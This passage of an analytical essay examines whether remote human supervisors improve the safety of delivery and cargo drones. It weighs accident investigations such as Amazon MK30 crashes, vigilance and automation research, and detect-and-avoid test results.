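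Investigators can also record a machine's error as a person's. In February 2025 Amazon tested how its MK30 delivery drone would react to another drone flying above it. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit a cart that the testers had put in the delivery area. After landing, it rose again without a command, began to swing and crashed. The report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, attributes the crash to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. But the findings, as reposted by the blog Adam Report (2025), include the code "Aircraft control - Pilot", so a researcher who counted codes would include this crash among the human errors.

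Successful rescues, by contrast, rarely enter the statistics. If a supervisor sees a storm coming and recalls a drone, there is no damage to report. Even a partial rescue counts as an accident. In April 2025, a V-BAT drone lost all engine power during a test flight in Arizona when the throttle mechanism failed. The pilot steered it to a safe place before it hit the ground, according to another federal record on Adam Report (2025). The flight appears in the database as an accident because the drone suffered substantial damage.

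The share of accidents attributed to human error can make good crews look worse than bad ones. Suppose equipment fails on 100 flights, and one group of crews rescues 80 of them but causes ten other accidents by mistake. That makes 30 accidents, a third of them due to human error. A second group makes the same ten mistakes but rescues only five of the failing aircraft. That makes 105 accidents, less than a tenth of them due to human error. Removing the first group would raise the number of accidents from 30 to 100, while removing the second would lower it from 105 to 100.

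The Predator's 67% therefore does not show whether crews did more good than harm. Studies of less serious events can help a little. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) included safety incidents along with accidents in its sample of 95 Predator cases. But researchers need a count of interventions, with an estimate of what would have happened without each one. The FAA already requires UPS to report holds that its pilots order because of traffic, so such a count is possible for at least some delivery companies.

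### Delivery and cargo accidents since late 2024

Individual investigations show more clearly what a supervisor could have done. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews had checked the surrounding rooftops at 6:58 am and found no obstructions. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next check was not due until about midday. The first drone's track ends at 9:49:03, about 150 feet (46 metres) short of the crane. These details come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent copy of the federal record. Without a sensor that could detect the boom, a remote supervisor could have saved that drone only by knowing about the crane.

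Someone who noticed that the first drone had vanished could have kept the second on the ground. The second drone left for its delivery at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's track ended, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The published facts don't establish what the supervisor knew in those seven minutes. Software could also have prevented the second crash by stopping departures along any route where a drone had gone silent. AOPA told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle suggested "a systemic problem", as quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon resumed deliveries within days, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

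Amazon had already lost two drones at its Oregon test range in December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that, after a software update, an MK30 wrongly sensed that it had landed and cut its motors 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground. A second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. The article says rain confused the sensors, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. An object falls 66 metres in less than four seconds, so nobody could have saved either drone once its motors stopped. As in Tolleson, a person could have helped in the minutes after the first crash.

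Williams describes a Fire Scout hovering at 500 feet in November 2000. Its antennas had already been damaged, so it measured its height as two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet and shut down its engine as if it had landed.

Overhead wires pose another kind of problem. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, then struck a fibre-optic cable on its way up and lost a propeller. It hit a neighbour's garage and ended up in power lines, according to *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026). The drone weighs about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), but nobody was hurt. The customer, Jim Brennan, told reporters he remembered thinking just before the collision, "It's going to come up under that wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*).

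Brennan could see the wire but couldn't stop the drone. A remote supervisor might have been able to stop it, but would have needed a clear view of a thin cable at the right moment in one flight among many. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. A button that lets the customer delay the drone's departure might have helped more than closer monitoring from the control room, although customers could misuse it.

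A year earlier, in Waco, Texas, another MK30 clipped an internet cable after a delivery and landed automatically. According to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight in such an emergency and scans the ground for a clear place to land. In Waco it did this with damaged propellers and injured no one. The software limited the harm faster than a remote supervisor could have.

Having more people doesn't guarantee an intervention either. On 17 March 2026 a Pyka Pelican Cargo, a fixed-wing drone, hit a tree while landing on a test flight in West Virginia. The crew included a pilot in command, a remote pilot, a control station operator and two observers, one of them level with the tallest known obstacle. They could take manual control, and had made several passes to check the approach. According to NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), the crew had measured the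 trees against the height of the runway, but the trees stood on lower ground, so the planning software placed the treetops too low. The crew had also missed one tree about 15 feet (4.6 metres) taller than the others.

Any of the crew could in principle have called off the landing, but it is hard to judge from the ground whether a wing will clear a tree. People made the mistake in planning and then failed to catch it in flight. The aircraft had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which the NTSB pointed out could have detected the tree and let the aircraft abort by itself.

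A British accident shows that the means of intervention can itself be dangerous. On 25 March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca, a 39-kilogram drone, was flying towards a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry. The remote pilot was several miles away, and the operator had placed a safety pilot at the landing site with a controller that could take over the aircraft. The safety pilot's switch was still set to "disarm" from an earlier landing. When the drone came within range of that controller, its motors stopped 60 metres above a public wood. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch blames a software bug combined with the mismatch between the two pilots' controllers (AAIB, 2025). The fault also disabled the emergency parachute.

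The crew had flown five flights in about an hour without trouble. Their checklist didn't require the pilots to confirm the switch position to each other, according to *DUAS XX30*, a copy of the full report with comments by the safety charity CHIRP. This kind of mistake was already known. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, describes the transfer of control between stations as one of three main flight-control problems in drones. That same year, US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B in Arizona when its pilot moved to a second console whose lever was set to cut off the fuel.

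An override can prevent accidents, but it can also cause them. Designers can reduce the risk of causing one by making a controller match the aircraft's current state before it takes over. They can't remove that risk completely, because a stop button that never stopped a healthy aircraft by mistake would need a way to detect what the supervisor intended.

Sometimes a person notices a problem but has too little time to prevent a crash. In April 2026, a Tekever AR3 drone stalled at Aberporth in Wales because its pilot had not checked its speed before switching to fixed-wing flight. An observer triggered the parachute, but the drone hit the ground before the canopy could fill, according to AAIB (2026).

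### Supervisors with too little to do

The supervisor in the 22-second example was already watching the right screen. On most flights nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that normally moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the next.

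Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for failures, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and knowledge of what the system has been doing, which takes time to rebuild.

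Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision better or faster than a person can, the person can't properly check it in real time. At best, the operator can judge whether the result looks reasonable. She concluded that the systems that need intervention least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience from the job itself.

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complicates this argument. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, had people supervise a fleet of simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did much of the work. The participants were distracted most of the time, and their attention to the task fell as the hours passed. But they performed better in some respects, and worse in others, than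 participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload.

Participants also tended to settle at a similar level of activity, well above what the mission required, however little the task demanded. The busier ones did better at searching for and destroying targets, but their extra commands interfered with the automation's tracking. A bored drone supervisor might interfere in the same way by adjusting routes that were already good enough, as people with only two robots did in the Crandall and Cummings experiment.

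A later analysis by Cummings and colleagues, "Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control" (2013), gives more detail on the sessions, which lasted four hours and used a system that needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best participant switched regularly between the task and other things, and scored only 1% below the best.

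People therefore don't need to pay constant attention to perform well on average, at least when the system alerts them when it needs help and can wait for an answer. Preventing a collision is harder, because someone who looks up every few minutes can do well over four hours and still miss the 30 seconds in which they needed to act. Hart's participants also saw targets at a low but steady rate, whereas a delivery supervisor might wait months for an emergency. The four Wing pilots who missed a change in the wind in the trials by Adams and colleagues were closer to the supervisor's situation, and they also answered questions well on average.

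Companies could allow for these limits by using loud alarms, shorter shifts and short practice emergencies during quiet periods, instead of telling supervisors to stare at a map. Practice emergencies would also produce the response-time data that regulators lack. But an alarm helps only with problems the software can recognise, and the main reason for keeping a person is to handle the problems it can't.

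### Human eyes against detection equipment

The comparison between people and machines is clearest for spotting other aircraft, because researchers have measured both. In flight tests analysed by John Andrews of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, pilots with no warning saw the other aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters (56%), at a median distance of about 1.8 kilometres. When equipment alerted pilots to the traffic and showed them where to look, they saw it in 57 of 66 encounters (86%), at a median distance of about 2.6 kilometres.

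Drones are much harder to see than aeroplanes. In *Cleared to Land*, Wallace, Vance and colleagues (2019) tested whether pilots on final approach could spot a small drone near the runway. The pilots saw it on 12 of 40 passes. They spotted it on 9 of the 18 passes when it was moving but only 3 of the 22 when it hovered, since the eye picks up movement more easily than a still dot. According to a Flight Safety Foundation account, apparently of the same trials, the pilots knew they might meet a drone. A crop-spraying pilot on an ordinary working day would have less reason to look for one.

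Trained crews can also fail to see and avoid large aircraft. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB announced its findings in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. According to KEYT, a Californian television station, the NTSB criticises the FAA in its final report for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and faults an "overreliance" on pilots looking out for other aircraft.

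Cameras on drones can now do a similar job at shorter range. In *AirTrack* (2022), Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested one such system in flight against a light aeroplane and a helicopter. It tracked more than 95% of aircraft up to 700 metres away. That is just enough for the drone in the earlier example, which needed 675 metres to avoid the aeroplane by itself. With an attentive supervisor deciding, it needed 1.7 kilometres. If the drone had to wait for a person to respond to the camera's warning, the aircraft would meet before the drone started to descend.

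Longer-range equipment changes that result. A receiver can pick up ADS-B position broadcasts from tens of kilometres away, which gives a supervisor several minutes to choose a new route. Ground radar can also give enough time within the area it covers. Human judgement is therefore most useful for avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position, while automatic avoidance matters most for other aircraft.

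ASTM's standard for small drones limits how often systems for avoiding other aircraft may fail. Compared with a drone that does nothing to avoid other aircraft, a drone with a compliant system may have at most 18% as many near collisions with aircraft that broadcast their position, and 30% as many with those that don't. In Andrews's tests, pilots who got no warning never saw 44% of the aircraft they met. The comparison is rough because seeing an aircraft isn't the same as avoiding it, and because manufacturers rely heavily on simulations to show that they meet the standard. Even so, the equipment doesn't have to be very good to do better than a person keeping watch unaided.

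### Rare events and several failures at once

Supporters of human control can concede that the machine should handle the last few seconds. Their best argument is that a person can sometimes work out a sensible response to an event that no designer planned for, or to a combination of failures that nobody has met before. A drone with 50 components that could each fail has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 possible groups of three, which is more than any manufacturer can test.

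In November 2010 an engine broke apart on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, damaging the wiring, hydraulics and fuel system. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit. They spent about 50 minutes working through the aircraft's warnings, decided against some of the recommended fuel transfers, and landed in Singapore with all 469 people safe. An automatic system that followed its procedures step by step might well have made things worse.

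The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had less time in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines shortly after take-off from New York. The checklist for losing both engines was designed for a much greater height. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people survived. Investigators had pilots try the return to the airport in a simulator. Some reached a runway by turning back immediately, but an attempt failed when it included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do. Even an excellent crew may need half a minute before it can act in an unfamiliar emergency.

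Unlike a drone supervisor, these crews could feel and hear their aircraft, had only one to look after, and had thousands of hours of practice. People can also rescue an aircraft from a distance, as Navy operators did with the Fire Scout in 2010, but those operators too were concentrating on a single aircraft. A supervisor with thirty drones would first have to work out which one had the problem.

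The argument is also weaker for aircraft with nobody on board. The Qantas crew had to save the aeroplane to save the passengers, but a company can sacrifice a parcel drone. In many emergencies the drone only needs to come down somewhere harmless, and stored landing places or a scan like the MK30's will often be enough. A supervisor helps most when those fail and there is still time to steer, as the V-BAT's pilot did. A large cargo aircraft, or one with passengers, has fewer safe places to land, and the ability to improvise matters much more.

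Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly here, because supervisors have had the least practice with the rarest emergencies. Regular simulator training is the obvious remedy, and it would be cheap for a large delivery company. In the earlier Zipline illustration, nine supervisors could cover 3,000 deliveries a day. If each trained for four hours a month at $50 an hour, the wages would cost $1,800 a month, or about two cents a delivery. With one pilot per aircraft, the same training for 131 people would cost about 29 cents a delivery.
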